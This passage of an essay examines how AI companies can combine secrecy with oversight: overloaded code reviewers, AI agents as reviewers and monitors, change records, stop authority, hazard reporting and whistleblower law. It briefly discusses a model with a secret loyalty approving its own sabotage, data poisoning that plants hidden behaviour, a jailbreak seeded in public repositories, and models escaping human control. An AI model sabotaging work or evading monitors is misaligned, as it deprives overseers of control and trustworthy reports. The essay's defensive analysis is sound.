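The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but silently approved about twice as many as before. Reviewers don't seem to have been more lenient with AI-written work. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review. They got slightly more comments and took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to completion. Reviewers had too much to review, and by the end AI had written about 90 per cent of it.

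This caused no obvious drop in quality. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written work with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught what people missed, or perhaps human reviews had never caught much. Few of the review comments that Bacchelli and Bird studied at Microsoft were about defects, after all. But a developer undoes a change only after noticing that something is wrong with it. A change that works as its author intended, for a purpose the company would reject, wouldn't appear in these figures.

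The company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on what its developers could spend on it, so other firms may see smaller shifts. But Bodkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in public AI projects, using data from 224 organisations. Reviewers looked at about 80 per cent of changes with no detectable AI involvement, much as they had in early 2024, but wrote fewer than half as many comments per thousand lines. For changes with signs of AI use, the comment rate fell to 36 per cent of its early-2024 level. Some of the fall may be because changes have got longer. Many developers leave no trace of their AI use, so the first group includes some changes made with AI.

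People at the leading AI companies describe the same pressure. In some teams at Anthropic, reading everything Claude produces in interactive sessions could take more than half the working week, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026). Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

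### A secret purpose and an unread one

Nobody at the software company was hiding anything from the reviewers, who could have opened the project plan or asked the author why a change was needed. Suppose a reviewer has ten hours a week and takes half an hour to work out what each change is for. She can do this for 20 changes a week. If she gets 40, she approves the other 20 without knowing their purpose, just as she would if they belonged to a codeword project.

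Withheld information and lack of time need different remedies. If someone has withheld a change's purpose from a reviewer, extra time won't help her. If she lacks time, she needs fewer changes to review, more colleagues, or a short, reliable statement of the reason for each change, rather than access to more files. Compartments make a shortage of time worse, because a reviewer who has to send a formal request and wait for a reply is even less likely to ask what a change is for. The company's records will show the same approval whether she understood the change, couldn't find out what it was for or never looked.

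Changes that nobody ever had a reason for also become more common with agents, because an agent may keep whichever setting scores best. If somebody later asks why the company uses that setting, a model can produce a sensible explanation, but may be inventing it. Then perhaps nobody has the understanding that Naur thought programmers carry in their heads. One Anthropic employee described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why".

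Engineers may also become worse at working out reasons themselves. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI were worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding faults, and were not much faster on average. Experienced engineers working on code they know might lose less.

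### Agents as reviewers

Agents could also make purposes easier to trace. When Bankman-Fried wanted an exemption for Alameda, he could simply tell two engineers. Someone who wants an agent to do the same work normally has to make the request in a form the company can store. The agent can attach that request to the change, list the files it consulted and explain each choice, steps that busy people tend to skip. An engineer who inherits the change two years later could then look up the reason for it.

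A request that gives a false reason will produce a false record, since an agent told that a file is for the lawyers will write that down. The agent's account of its own reasoning may also be wrong, as Anthropic found when it investigated the attacks during its tests. A false reason is still useful in a record, because somebody can later ask the lawyers whether it was true.

Agents can also read far more than people can. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error in Anthropic's systems to a thousandth of its earlier rate. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, partly because people struggle to keep so much unfamiliar code in mind. The purpose was unusually clear, and anyone could check the result by counting errors.

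Anthropic also has an automated reviewer read proposed changes before they go into its codebase. Looking back, the company found that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Its engineers had missed all of these bugs, so this is a gain, although the company didn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raised. A reviewer can also often recognise a bug without knowing what the change is for.

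Agents show more promise at comparing changes with one another. If a company makes 1,000 edits a week, there are 499,500 pairs that might interact badly. No person could check them all, but agents might, and they could find a pair such as the shortened answers and the relocated warnings before anyone trained a model on both. According to Mint, Anthropic has a second monitor that examines agents' work afterwards, partly to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person.

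Whoever chooses those 50 therefore has a lot of influence, and at present software does most of the choosing. If the same model writes the changes and reviews them, it may miss the same things both times, and a model with a secret loyalty could approve its own sabotage. Having another company's model review the changes would reduce these risks, but it would mean showing the code to a competitor's product.

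A reviewing agent also needs to know what to look for. The agent that Sheshadri and colleagues used to audit models sometimes had the evidence but asked about the wrong thing. An agent told only to look for bugs would probably approve both the grader edit and the moved warnings, since each change does what its author intended. To object to the moved warnings, it would have to know that the company wants users to see them.

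## Which organisational designs keep secrets and oversight together?

Anyone who knows that a company wants users to see safety warnings can object to an edit that hides them, even without knowing how the company trains its models. The purpose of a change is often worth much less to a thief than the technique behind it, so a company can disclose the purpose of many changes and still protect its research.

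Any design that combines secrecy with oversight has to settle who learns the purpose of a change and who can stop it. It will also expose some secrets and eventually fail, so how it fails matters. The simplest design is to let people talk freely inside the organisation and guard what leaves it. Robert Oppenheimer tried this at Los Alamos.

### The colloquium at Los Alamos

Oppenheimer insisted on free communication within the laboratory and accepted tight controls on its contact with the outside. According to the US Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, by June 1943 he was giving written material to anyone it would help to work more effectively or keep secrets more easily. Sharing material could help with secrecy because people who don't know what is secret can give it away by accident. The laboratory didn't regulate conversation, though it urged everyone to think before speaking.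 It also held a technical colloquium, which soon became weekly, where scientists heard about one another's work.

General Groves complained that the colloquium covered too much of the project. Oppenheimer replied that it raised morale, and they agreed to admit scientists but not technicians. The soldiers who ran the punched-card machines were presumably excluded, which would explain why Feynman later needed special permission to tell them what they were calculating. Groves still forbade discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at Oak Ridge, although Los Alamos needed both. One such engineering detail was the handling of uranium solution there, which alarmed Segrè when he saw it.

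Even with the colloquium, scientists at Los Alamos knew too little about the rest of the project. A committee that reviewed the laboratory in May 1943 noted that staff there had learned about uranium hydride, a possible bomb material, somewhat by accident. The physicist Edward Condon had resigned in April over the restrictions on contact with other sites. According to *Here's your damned organization chart*, he told Oppenheimer that the restrictions meant doing "an extremely difficult job with three hands tied behind your back".

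Two Los Alamos scientists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, spied for the Soviet Union without knowing about each other. Open discussion may have helped them learn about work outside their own groups, but both worked on implosion, so they would have had a great deal to pass on anyway.

### "Need to share" and the leaked cables

In its 2004 report, the 9/11 Commission called for a "need-to-share" culture across US intelligence in place of need-to-know. It objected that need-to-know assumes somebody can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. The CIA had learned in early 2000 that one future hijacker had a US visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles, but nobody put them on the government's watch list until August 2001.

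The commission wanted agencies to write each report first in a form that could be shared as widely as possible, without revealing how they had obtained the information. A reader who needed more could ask for it, and the system would keep a record of who had seen what.

After the attacks, the State Department put many of its diplomatic cables on a classified network that the armed forces also used. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied more than 250,000 of them and gave them to WikiLeaks, which began publishing them that November. Manning had permission to use the network, but no analyst could have needed so many cables, which would take more than 4,000 hours to read at one a minute. The State Department responded by disconnecting its database from the network, so analysts with good reasons to read the cables lost access too.

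The leak is strong evidence against opening a large collection to many people without monitoring how much each person takes. It is weaker evidence against the commission's plan, which included controls on access and records of use. But those records might have identified Manning only afterwards. To prevent the copying, the department would have needed to limit how much one person could download.

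### Six narrower designs

A company that wants neither strict compartments nor an open network can choose among six narrower designs, or combine them.

| Design | Who learns the purpose | Who can stop the change | What secret it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A record attached to each change | Everyone who handles the change | Nobody new | The aim, and perhaps a hint of the technique |
| Approval by a second person | One more person | That person | Whatever the approver has to see |
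| A reviewer with access to several compartments | A small permanent team | The team, or the board it reports to | Several compartments, to a few people |
| Stop authority for operators | Nobody new | Any operator | Almost nothing |
| Free circulation of warnings about hazards | Usually nobody new | Whoever receives a warning and can act on it | The danger, and perhaps where it arose |
| Answers to an overseer's questions without the underlying data | The overseer, in part | Whoever has the power to act on the answer | The answer, and what people can infer from it |

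### A record of what each change is for

Whoever orders a change could attach a short record that gives its purpose, its expected effect and the name of an owner who will answer questions, but leaves out the technique. This is close to the commission's idea of writing the most shareable version first. The logged channel that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe for sending summaries between compartments could also carry these records.

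The two edits might together teach a model to leave out safety warnings. The owner of the grader edit might record that answers should become about a fifth shorter and keep every warning. The owner of the other edit might record that users should get their answer sooner and still read the warning below it. Anyone who read both records could see that the grader edit might lead the model to cut the warnings the second owner was relying on. A tester who did not know how either edit worked could also count the warnings after training and compare the count with the owners' predictions.

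A record is harder to write when the purpose of the change is itself valuable, as with the maths problems meant to test a new way of teaching a model to check its own work. The owner could give the purpose as "better accuracy in maths" and add an instruction to keep the problems with wrong solutions. The engineer would know enough not to spoil the file, but a thief who read the record would learn that the method uses wrong solutions, which might be a useful clue.

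Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping records of a company's training data and its sources, along with logs that nobody can alter. They describe how the security researcher Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, which let users get around the model's safety restrictions. They also cite experiments in which 250 malicious documents planted a hidden behaviour in models of very different sizes. If that many were scattered among a billion documents, someone who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1 in 400 chance of seeing one. With a record of each document's source, the company could at least find everything that came from a suspect repository.

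Records can be vague or false, and they go out of date. "Improve quality" would fit almost any change, so a company would have to reject records whose expected effect nobody could test. When an owner leaves, somebody has to take over the record or it soon becomes useless. A thief could also learn a lot about the company's plans from a complete set of records, even if no single record revealed much. After the cables leak, it would be careless to let every employee download the full set.

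Software developers already write descriptions of their changes, and the reviewers whom Bacchelli and Bird interviewed at Microsoft relied on them. But a description of code usually explains what the code does rather than what it is for. For training data and graders, a record of their purpose that compartments can share is still a proposal.

### What a second approver has to see

Many companies require a second person to approve a change. The value of this approval depends on how often the reviewer would also approve a harmful change.

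Suppose an approver who sees only a summary lets through 98 per cent of harmless changes and 95 per cent of harmful ones. By Bayes' rule, her approval multiplies the odds of harm by 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97, so it is almost no evidence that a change is harmless. An approver who sees the file, the record and the test results might let through 95 per cent of harmless changes but only 40 per cent of harmful ones. Her approval would cut the odds of harm by more than half.

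The second approver also needs at least one piece of evidence that the requester doesn't control. If the record names the lawyers as the source of a request, she should be able to ask them whether they made it. Otherwise a dishonest requester can write a false record that fits the file.

The best-known evidence on approval comes from *Accelerate* (2018), for which Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim surveyed software professionals over four years. Teams that needed approval from an outside body, such as a manager or a change board, released software less often and took longer to deliver changes and recover from failures, and their changes were no less likely to fail. Teams that used peer review or had no approval process did better. Requiring outside approval only for high-risk changes made no clear difference to performance.

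These results come from people's own accounts of their teams, and a company may set up a change board because its software is already fragile. They also concern ordinary failures, such as a website that stops working, which people usually notice quickly. A model that has learned to hide an investigation may cause no such failure. The study is good evidence that a distant board working from a summary won't catch many mistakes, but it doesn't show that outsiders are useless against deliberate harm.

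A colleague on the same team is the best person to find a mistake in a change, but she may share the loyalties of the person who made it or report to the same manager. For high-risk changes, a company could therefore ask for two approvals, one from a colleague who checks the work and one from an outsider who checks the purpose with the person said to have requested it. The outsider's check is narrow enough to do quickly, but it still fails if she has more requests than she can read, as happened to reviewers at the software company that doubled its output with AI.

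### Someone who can see across compartments

Neither approver would find a danger that arises from two changes in different compartments, or connect clues that three operators hold separately. To catch these, a company needs a cross-compartment reviewer, a person or team allowed to see enough of several compartments to judge how their work combines. The reviewer should report to the board, because an executive with the power to dismiss the reviewer can also withhold information.

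The closest precedent is the oversight of special access programmes, US military projects with tighter restrictions than their classification level alone requires. Under *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, the Defense Department may not start one until 30 days after it notifies the defence committees of Congress. The law also provides for an annual report that briefly describes each programme, its milestones and its costs. For a new programme, the department must justify the special status and identify existing programmes with a similar technology or mission, so someone has to look across the compartments. An editorial note lists the annual reports, but not the 30-day rule, for termination at the end of 2021.

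If the Secretary of Defense decides that including some information in a report would harm national security, he can leave it out, but he must then give it, with his reasons, to the chair and the most senior opposition member of each committee. Even the information he leaves out therefore reaches people from both parties whom he didn't choose. An older Department of Defense regulation also requires a central committee within the department to approve or reject every special access programme, unless the secretary or his deputy exempts it.

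An AI company could adopt much of this. Anyone opening a compartment would first have to tell a committee of the board and list every other compartment working on the same model. The company would have to define compartments by what they restrict, so that a manager couldn't avoid oversight by choosing a different label. The U.S. Code has a separate section requiring similar reports on programmes under "alternative compensatory control measures", another way to restrict access.

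The A-12, a stealth attack aircraft for the US Navy, shows how this kind of oversight can fail. In April 1990 the Secretary of Defense told Congress that it would fly by early 1991 and stay within the contract's cost limit. Five weeks later the manufacturers told the Navy that the aircraft would be late, cost more than they could absorb and miss some specifications, according to *Navy's A-12 Avenger*, a report from Congress's audit office, the GAO. The secretary cancelled the aircraft in January 1991.

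Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* describes a Pentagon analyst who spotted a possible overrun early, a programme manager who kept saying the aircraft was on track, and a report on its problems that somebody put away and forgot. The article lists excessive secrecy as one cause, alongside over-optimistic contractors and officials reluctant to challenge their superiors. According to the Los Angeles Times (1990), the Navy's own inquiry blamed an "abiding cultural problem", and a senior Navy official said bad news had to be passed up to superiors.

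The A-12's failure shows the weakness of relying on reports from the people under review. It doesn't count against the 30-day rule, which didn't yet exist when the programme began. A cross-compartment reviewer should be able to open any file and speak to any operator without going through their manager, and needs enough technical knowledge to recognise a problem.

A reviewer who knows the whole method is an excellent target for a spy. In the earlier example of a training method split among four groups, the chance that all four parts leak in a year was about 0.24 per cent. Adding five reviewers who know the whole method, each as likely to leak it as anyone else, would roughly triple the chance of a full leak, to 0.74 per cent. The company can reduce the added risk by having the reviewers work mainly from records of purpose and effect, and open the technical files only when something looks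 wrong.

This design is mostly untried in AI. Safety audits of whole organisations are uncommon, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities.

### The right to stop

Stop authority is an operator's right to halt a change or a training run without first proving it harmful. OpenAI's labellers did not have this right in 2019, when a reversed sign in the reward caused a model to learn to write the text they rated lowest.

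How freely operators should use it depends on what a stop costs. If p is the probability that a change is harmful, H the cost of the harm and C the cost of stopping, then an operator should stop when pH is greater than C, which means when

p > C / H

Suppose a harmful file would cost the company $1 million. If holding it until the next day costs $2,000, an engineer should hold it when she thinks the chance of harm is above 0.2 per cent. If the file is already in a training run and halting the run costs $500,000, she should halt it only if she thinks the chance of harm is at least 50 per cent. A company can therefore let operators hold their own changes on a slight suspicion, and design its training runs so that staff can pause them cheaply.

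At Toyota, when a worker pulls a cord to report a problem, a team leader comes to help, and the line stops only if they can't fix it in time. This makes it easy to ask for help. An AI company could similarly let any operator with a question about a change hold it for a day while the change's owner answers. Only someone more senior could extend the hold.

Authority to stop work doesn't give operators more information. In the example of three clues in three places, each operator thought there was about a 0.1 per cent chance of harm, which was too low to justify even a stop that would cause little disruption. General Groves had a comparable rule on the Manhattan Project. He later testified that anyone who thought something would delay the project by even a day had a duty to telephone him directly. But most of them had to judge this with very little understanding of the project.

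A stop also fails if the requester can take the change to somebody else. If an engineer puts a file on hold, an executive might send it to another engineer or to a fresh copy of an AI agent. So the hold has to apply to the file, and only somebody independent of the requester should be able to lift it. Employees also have to believe that a mistaken stop won't harm their careers. A board could check this by comparing how often people stop changes with how their careers go afterwards.

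### Warnings that cross every boundary

An operator can stop a dangerous change only if she knows about the danger, and compartments can keep her from finding out. A company could exempt hazard warnings from its compartment rules and require anyone who finds a hazard to tell everyone it might affect.

Aviation has long used a similar idea. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake about how low they could fly and nearly hit the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA. The FAA then set up a system for reporting such incidents, but pilots were wary of confessing to a regulator that could punish them, so NASA, which had no power over them, took over the reports in 1976.

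Pilots, controllers and mechanics who report an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA's staff remove identifying details, warn the airlines or the FAA about serious hazards, and publish the reports in a searchable public database. Flying has become much safer since the scheme began in 1976, but for many reasons, and nobody can say how much the reports contributed. Because the reports are voluntary, they also can't show how common a hazard is. But the scheme has lasted for half a century, so people will evidently report their own mistakes if they trust whoever receives the reports.

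A hazard warning at an AI company would describe the symptom, the conditions that produce it and what to do. For example, it might warn staff against training on number lists from a model with a hidden preference without checking what the student model learns. Staff would not need to know which project had discovered this. Sometimes the warning would still reveal part of the secret, as an alert worker at Oak Ridge would have learned what the plant was making from a limit on uranium in water. The company could let a compartment's owner ask to delay a warning, but require a named person outside the compartment to decide within a day.

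Removing names from reports protects pilots in NASA's scheme because each is one of thousands. In a compartment of five people, it won't conceal who wrote a report, so staff there need protection from reprisal as well as anonymity. The scheme also wouldn't have helped with the uranium at Oak Ridge before Segrè's visit, because nobody there knew there was a hazard to report.

### Answers without the data

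Sometimes an overseer needs only one fact from a compartment. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "structured transparency" for systems that control who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with it. One of its examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which lets police learn whether a bag contains explosives without seeing what else is inside.

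They divide the problem into five parts. Suppose a board member wants to know whether the file that went into a training run is the one that the lawyers approved:

- Input privacy means that a program can compare the two files without her reading either.
- Output privacy means that she can't work out the files' contents from the answer.
- Input verification gives her evidence that the lawyers really approved that version, for example through a digital signature.
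- Output verification gives her evidence that the program made the comparison correctly.
- Flow governance settles who can change the procedure, so that an executive can't quietly replace the question with an easier one.

Cryptographers have developed ways to compute on data while keeping it secret. With homomorphic encryption, a computer calculates on data that stays encrypted, which takes a great deal of computing power even for simple tasks. With secure multi-party computation, several computers carry out a calculation together without revealing their data to one another. This takes less computing power, but the computers must exchange many more messages.

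According to Trask and colleagues, ordinary oversight has three problems. The first is that anyone who receives information can copy it, so its owner loses control of it. The second is that facts come bundled together, as when a customer proves her age with a driving licence that also shows her address. An organisation can avoid both problems by appointing a trusted overseer, but this creates the third, because the overseer then knows more than anybody else and somebody has to watch them. A cross-compartment reviewer raises the same problem, though she would have less information to leak if a program could answer most of her questions.

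But each answer reveals something. Ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify a secret setting with 1,000 possible values, because ten answers can distinguish 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possibilities. The company therefore has to limit the questions or approve them in advance. This makes the overseer less useful, because she often can't tell what to ask next until she has seen the previous answer.

A program also can't determine why somebody wanted a change. It can confirm that a lawyer signed the request, but not that the lawyer gave the real reasons for it. Structured transparency is therefore better for checking whether people did what they said they would do than for judging whether they should do it.

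*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, by Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, proposes similar tools for outside scrutiny of AI. In one version that Casper and Mindermann describe, evaluators test a model without access to its weights, and the developer doesn't learn exactly which tests they ran. They report that such secure methods are known to be possible, but that companies have put little of this into practice. Somebody still has to decide how much access each evaluation needs and build systems that work efficiently.

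### What AI companies have adopted

AI companies have reported using parts of several of these designs, mostly after something went wrong. Anthropic's specifications for its training environments come close to change records, as do the test set-ups that Irregular plans to agree on with its customers. OpenAI's promise to let testers' impressions block a release is a limited form of stop authority.

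AI companies' published safety frameworks have dealt mainly with decisions about whole models. Anthropic promised in its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy to give ordinary staff summaries of its reports on dangerous capabilities and safeguards, with the most sensitive details removed, and to give a smaller group a fuller version. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework let employees request a summary of test results and of the internal safety group's recommendation, within limits for very sensitive information. An engineer could use such a summary to judge whether a model was fit for release, but probably not to find out why a particular file was in its training data.

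Companies keep revising these frameworks. Casper and Mindermann note that some did so when their models crossed earlier risk thresholds or when new regulations took effect. They also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, so a company may gain more from consistently using a simple design than from waiting for better cryptography.

### The data file at a company with compartments

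The file of 2,000 conversations about companies and the people who run them can show how the designs would work together. Suppose the company has formal compartments, as at RAND's third level, and a team in a compartment called HERON made the file. The researcher who led the work is the file's owner.

Before the file leaves HERON, she writes a record of the change. She states that its purpose is to reduce the risk that the assistant will defame someone, and she names the lawyer who asked for it. She adds that the assistant is expected to stop speculating about undisclosed wrongdoing but still describe court judgments and published investigations. She leaves out how HERON generates and selects its conversations, the part a rival would want. The system then prompts the lawyer to confirm the request under his own log-in.

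| Person | What they can read | Whom they may ask, and what | What they may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The file, and how HERON made it | The lawyer, about what he wants | Write and correct the record |
| Engineer who adds the file | The record and the file | The owner, how to handle the file; the lawyer, whether he asked for it | Hold the file for a day |
| Tester | The record, and the answers of models trained with and without the file | The owner, about the expected effect | Fail the change |
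| Second approver, who doesn't report to the owner | The record, the file and the test results | The owner, the engineer, the tester and the lawyer, about anything in the record | Refuse approval |
| Cross-compartment reviewer | Every record for that model, and any file on request | Anyone, including executives, about anything | Hold the change and report to the board |

Suppose the lawyer's request is genuine, but the trained model refuses to discuss published court judgments. The tester knows from the record that this is wrong, so she can fail the change without reading the file or learning anything about HERON's methods. Without the record, she might have reported only that the model had become more cautious, and somebody might have judged the change a success.

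The cross-compartment reviewer may notice a combined effect that nobody else can see. For example, one team's change might make the model less willing to discuss past investigations, while another team removes old news articles from the training data to save space. Each change could look harmless in its own record, but together they could leave the model knowing little about those investigations and unwilling to discuss them. The reviewer can ask both owners to test the changes together.

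Suppose the executive who owns shares in a firm under investigation wants the file. If he invents a request from the lawyers, the lawyer won't confirm it. If he has the matter declared too secret to record, the company's rules should still require that the cross-compartment reviewer be told the purpose and count the exemption in her report to the board. If he orders the engineer to skip the procedure, she has a clear reason to refuse, because even a secret project would have to follow it.

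The executive would do better to encourage a lawyer who is sincerely worried about defamation to ask for the file. The lawyer would confirm the request, and the record would be true, though it would omit the executive's motive. But the owner would have written in the expected effect that the assistant should still describe published investigations, so a file that suppressed them would fail its test. To suppress them, the executive would have to persuade her to change the expected effect, and the engineer, the approver and the reviewer could all read the new version. The procedure therefore limits what he can achieve, even though it can't reveal his motive.

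If a company makes 1,000 changes a week and each record takes ten minutes to write and check, the records alone will occupy about four people full-time. To reduce this work, the company could use the full procedure only for changes to training data, graders and safety filters, and let AI agents draft routine records from the requests they receive. It would also have to protect the collection of records as carefully as it protects HERON.

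Parts of this procedure have been used in software review, military oversight, car factories and aviation, but the combination is only a proposal. A company could test it by planting harmless mistakes among real changes, giving some teams the records and others only the files, and counting how many of the planted mistakes each group caught.

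## What must companies tell staff, regulators and outside auditors?

Companies can choose whether to keep change records and have cross-compartment reviewers. In a company with neither, an engineer who suspects something is wrong has to rely on whistleblower law, which works best for people who already know a lot about the problem.

These laws generally protect an employee only if she has reasonable grounds for what she reports. They set no minimum probability, but an operator who holds only one of the three clues in the earlier example, and so thinks the project is almost certainly harmless, would have trouble showing that she reasonably believed it was dangerous. All three clues together might be enough if the danger were grave, but the operators would have to share them, and the agreements they signed on joining their compartments may forbid that.

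### Agreements not to talk

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. They said ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

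The agreements that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe for compartments restrict which facts an employee can disclose, so someone who has signed one may be allowed to say that she is worried but not to explain why. A non-disparagement agreement instead restricts criticism, even when it is based on public facts.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which covers the most powerful AI models, overrides some of these agreements. A developer may not use a contract to stop certain employees from reporting a serious danger to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. A protected engineer in the ALPINE compartment could therefore take her worry to a safety specialist not on ALPINE's access list, if the specialist has that authority. The law would not protect her if she took it to an engineer in another compartment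 who had the other half of the evidence but no authority to investigate.

SB 53 protects employees who disclose information, but not those who go looking for it. An engineer who requests material from several compartments will set off alerts in RAND's scheme, and the company could discipline her before she had anything to report. The EU's whistleblower directive, by contrast, shields people from liability for how they obtained the information they report, unless obtaining it was itself a crime, such as hacking.

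The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also protects anyone who gives a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. It helps an engineer who suspects fraud more than one who suspects that a legal project is dangerous.

### Who has protection, and for what

The EU adopted its whistleblower directive in 2019, and its AI Act extends the directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The US Congress has not passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025.

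| | California's SB 53 | EU directive, for breaches of the AI Act | Proposed US Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers, contractors, job applicants and former staff, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer reprisals | Current and former employees, and independent contractors |
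| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's rules for developers | Actual or potential breaches | Breaches of federal law, failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger, and security lapses that could allow theft |
| To whom | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate | The company or a public authority, and the public in limited circumstances | Regulators, the Justice Department, Congress, or people inside the company |
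| What they must believe | They have reasonable cause to believe it | They have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true | They reasonably believe it |

California's other employees have some protection, because the state's general labour law lets any employee report a suspected breach of the law, including SB 53. But LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, points out that it is unclear who counts as responsible for critical safety incidents. The term could cover everyone who works on information security, or only part of the safety team. An engineer who adds data files to training runs might fall outside both readings. She may be the only person who has seen a sign of the problem, while the safety specialists who have the stronger protection may never have been told about the project.

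The danger must also meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape human control. LawAI expects this threshold to deter people from reporting, because it is hard to predict how much harm a new kind of risk will cause.

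The engineer with the file of conversations about companies would get little protection from this law even if she discovered the whole scheme, because a model that hides news of an investigation to protect an executive's shares is unlikely to kill anyone. The general labour law might protect her if the scheme broke another law, such as one against securities fraud, but she would have to know about the shares to recognise that.

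The proposed federal Act has a lower threshold, a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. According to Sayidali and colleagues, government employees have for decades had protection when they report such dangers, and courts haven't required them to show a catastrophe. They use the attack on Hugging Face as an example. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen it and warned a government body, it is unclear whether existing law would have protected her.

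The federal bill makes theft the easiest risk to report. It defines a security vulnerability as any lapse that "could potentially allow" somebody to acquire the technology, and it sets no minimum amount of harm. An engineer who finds an unlocked server would have to show less than one who finds a suspicious training file.

### Honest but unsure

An employee who has seen only a fragment of the evidence can easily report a suspicion in good faith, but may not be able to give good grounds for it. Accounts of the federal bill differ on whether she would need such grounds. Luskin writes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that employees need only act in good faith, whereas Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the standard as reasonable belief.

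SB 53 uses both standards. The largest developers must give covered employees an anonymous way to report dangers inside the company, and employees need only good faith to use it. The company must update the person who made the report every month and share reports with its directors every quarter, leaving out any director whom the report accuses. But the protection against retaliation requires reasonable cause. LawAI notes that an employee can therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under that section if the company punishes her. This danger is greatest in a small compartment, where few people could have made the report.

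Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. Under SB 53, an employee only has to show that her report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway. The state can fine the company up to $10,000 for retaliating, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million, but the employee can also sue for damages.

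Amendments to California's SB 53 removed contractors from its whistleblower protections, according to a California Assembly analysis. LawAI says that companies that evaluate models for developers also have no protection from retaliation. An employee of Irregular who had noticed traffic leaving a test network in the spring of 2026 could not have relied on SB 53 for protection. The federal bill would cover independent contractors, and the EU directive also covers people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers.

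SB 53 covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model, including later fine-tuning. A company might let only some staff see how much computation it has used, so an employee may not know whether the law applies to her employer. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have passed the threshold.

### No right to be told

None of these laws gives an employee a right to know what her work is for. SB 53 requires developers to tell covered employees about their whistleblower rights, but not about their projects. The EU directive and the proposed federal Act cover what people may report and what happens to them afterwards.

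SB 53 gives companies a reason to tell staff a little more. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and employees can go to the authorities if they reasonably believe a company hasn't done so. LawAI points out that a company can avoid mistaken complaints by telling its staff when it has reported an incident.

The law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, and its text doesn't limit this to public statements. A court might apply the ban to a manager's false explanation to an engineer, but only if the explanation concerned a catastrophic risk, so the ban wouldn't cover a false claim that a file was there to prevent defamation.

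Under US rules on hazardous chemicals, a manufacturer may keep a chemical's identity secret from the people who handle it, but must tell them its properties and effects. In a medical emergency, it must give the identity to the doctor treating them, and can ask for a confidentiality agreement afterwards. A similar rule for AI would entitle an operator to know a change's expected effect and any known hazards, but not the technique behind it. This rule would be harder to apply, because a laboratory can measure a chemical's toxicity, while a company may not know what a data file does until it has trained a model on it.

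### What regulators learn about models used in-house

AI companies often use a model internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it, which researchers call internal deployment. This matters for oversight because these models increasingly make the changes in AI development. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, designed to comply with any request. Such a model wouldn't be one of the "many hands" that might refuse to help with a harmful project.

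Customers, journalists and independent researchers can examine a released model, but not one that stays inside the company. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where US government inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where manufacturers must submit trial plans before testing.

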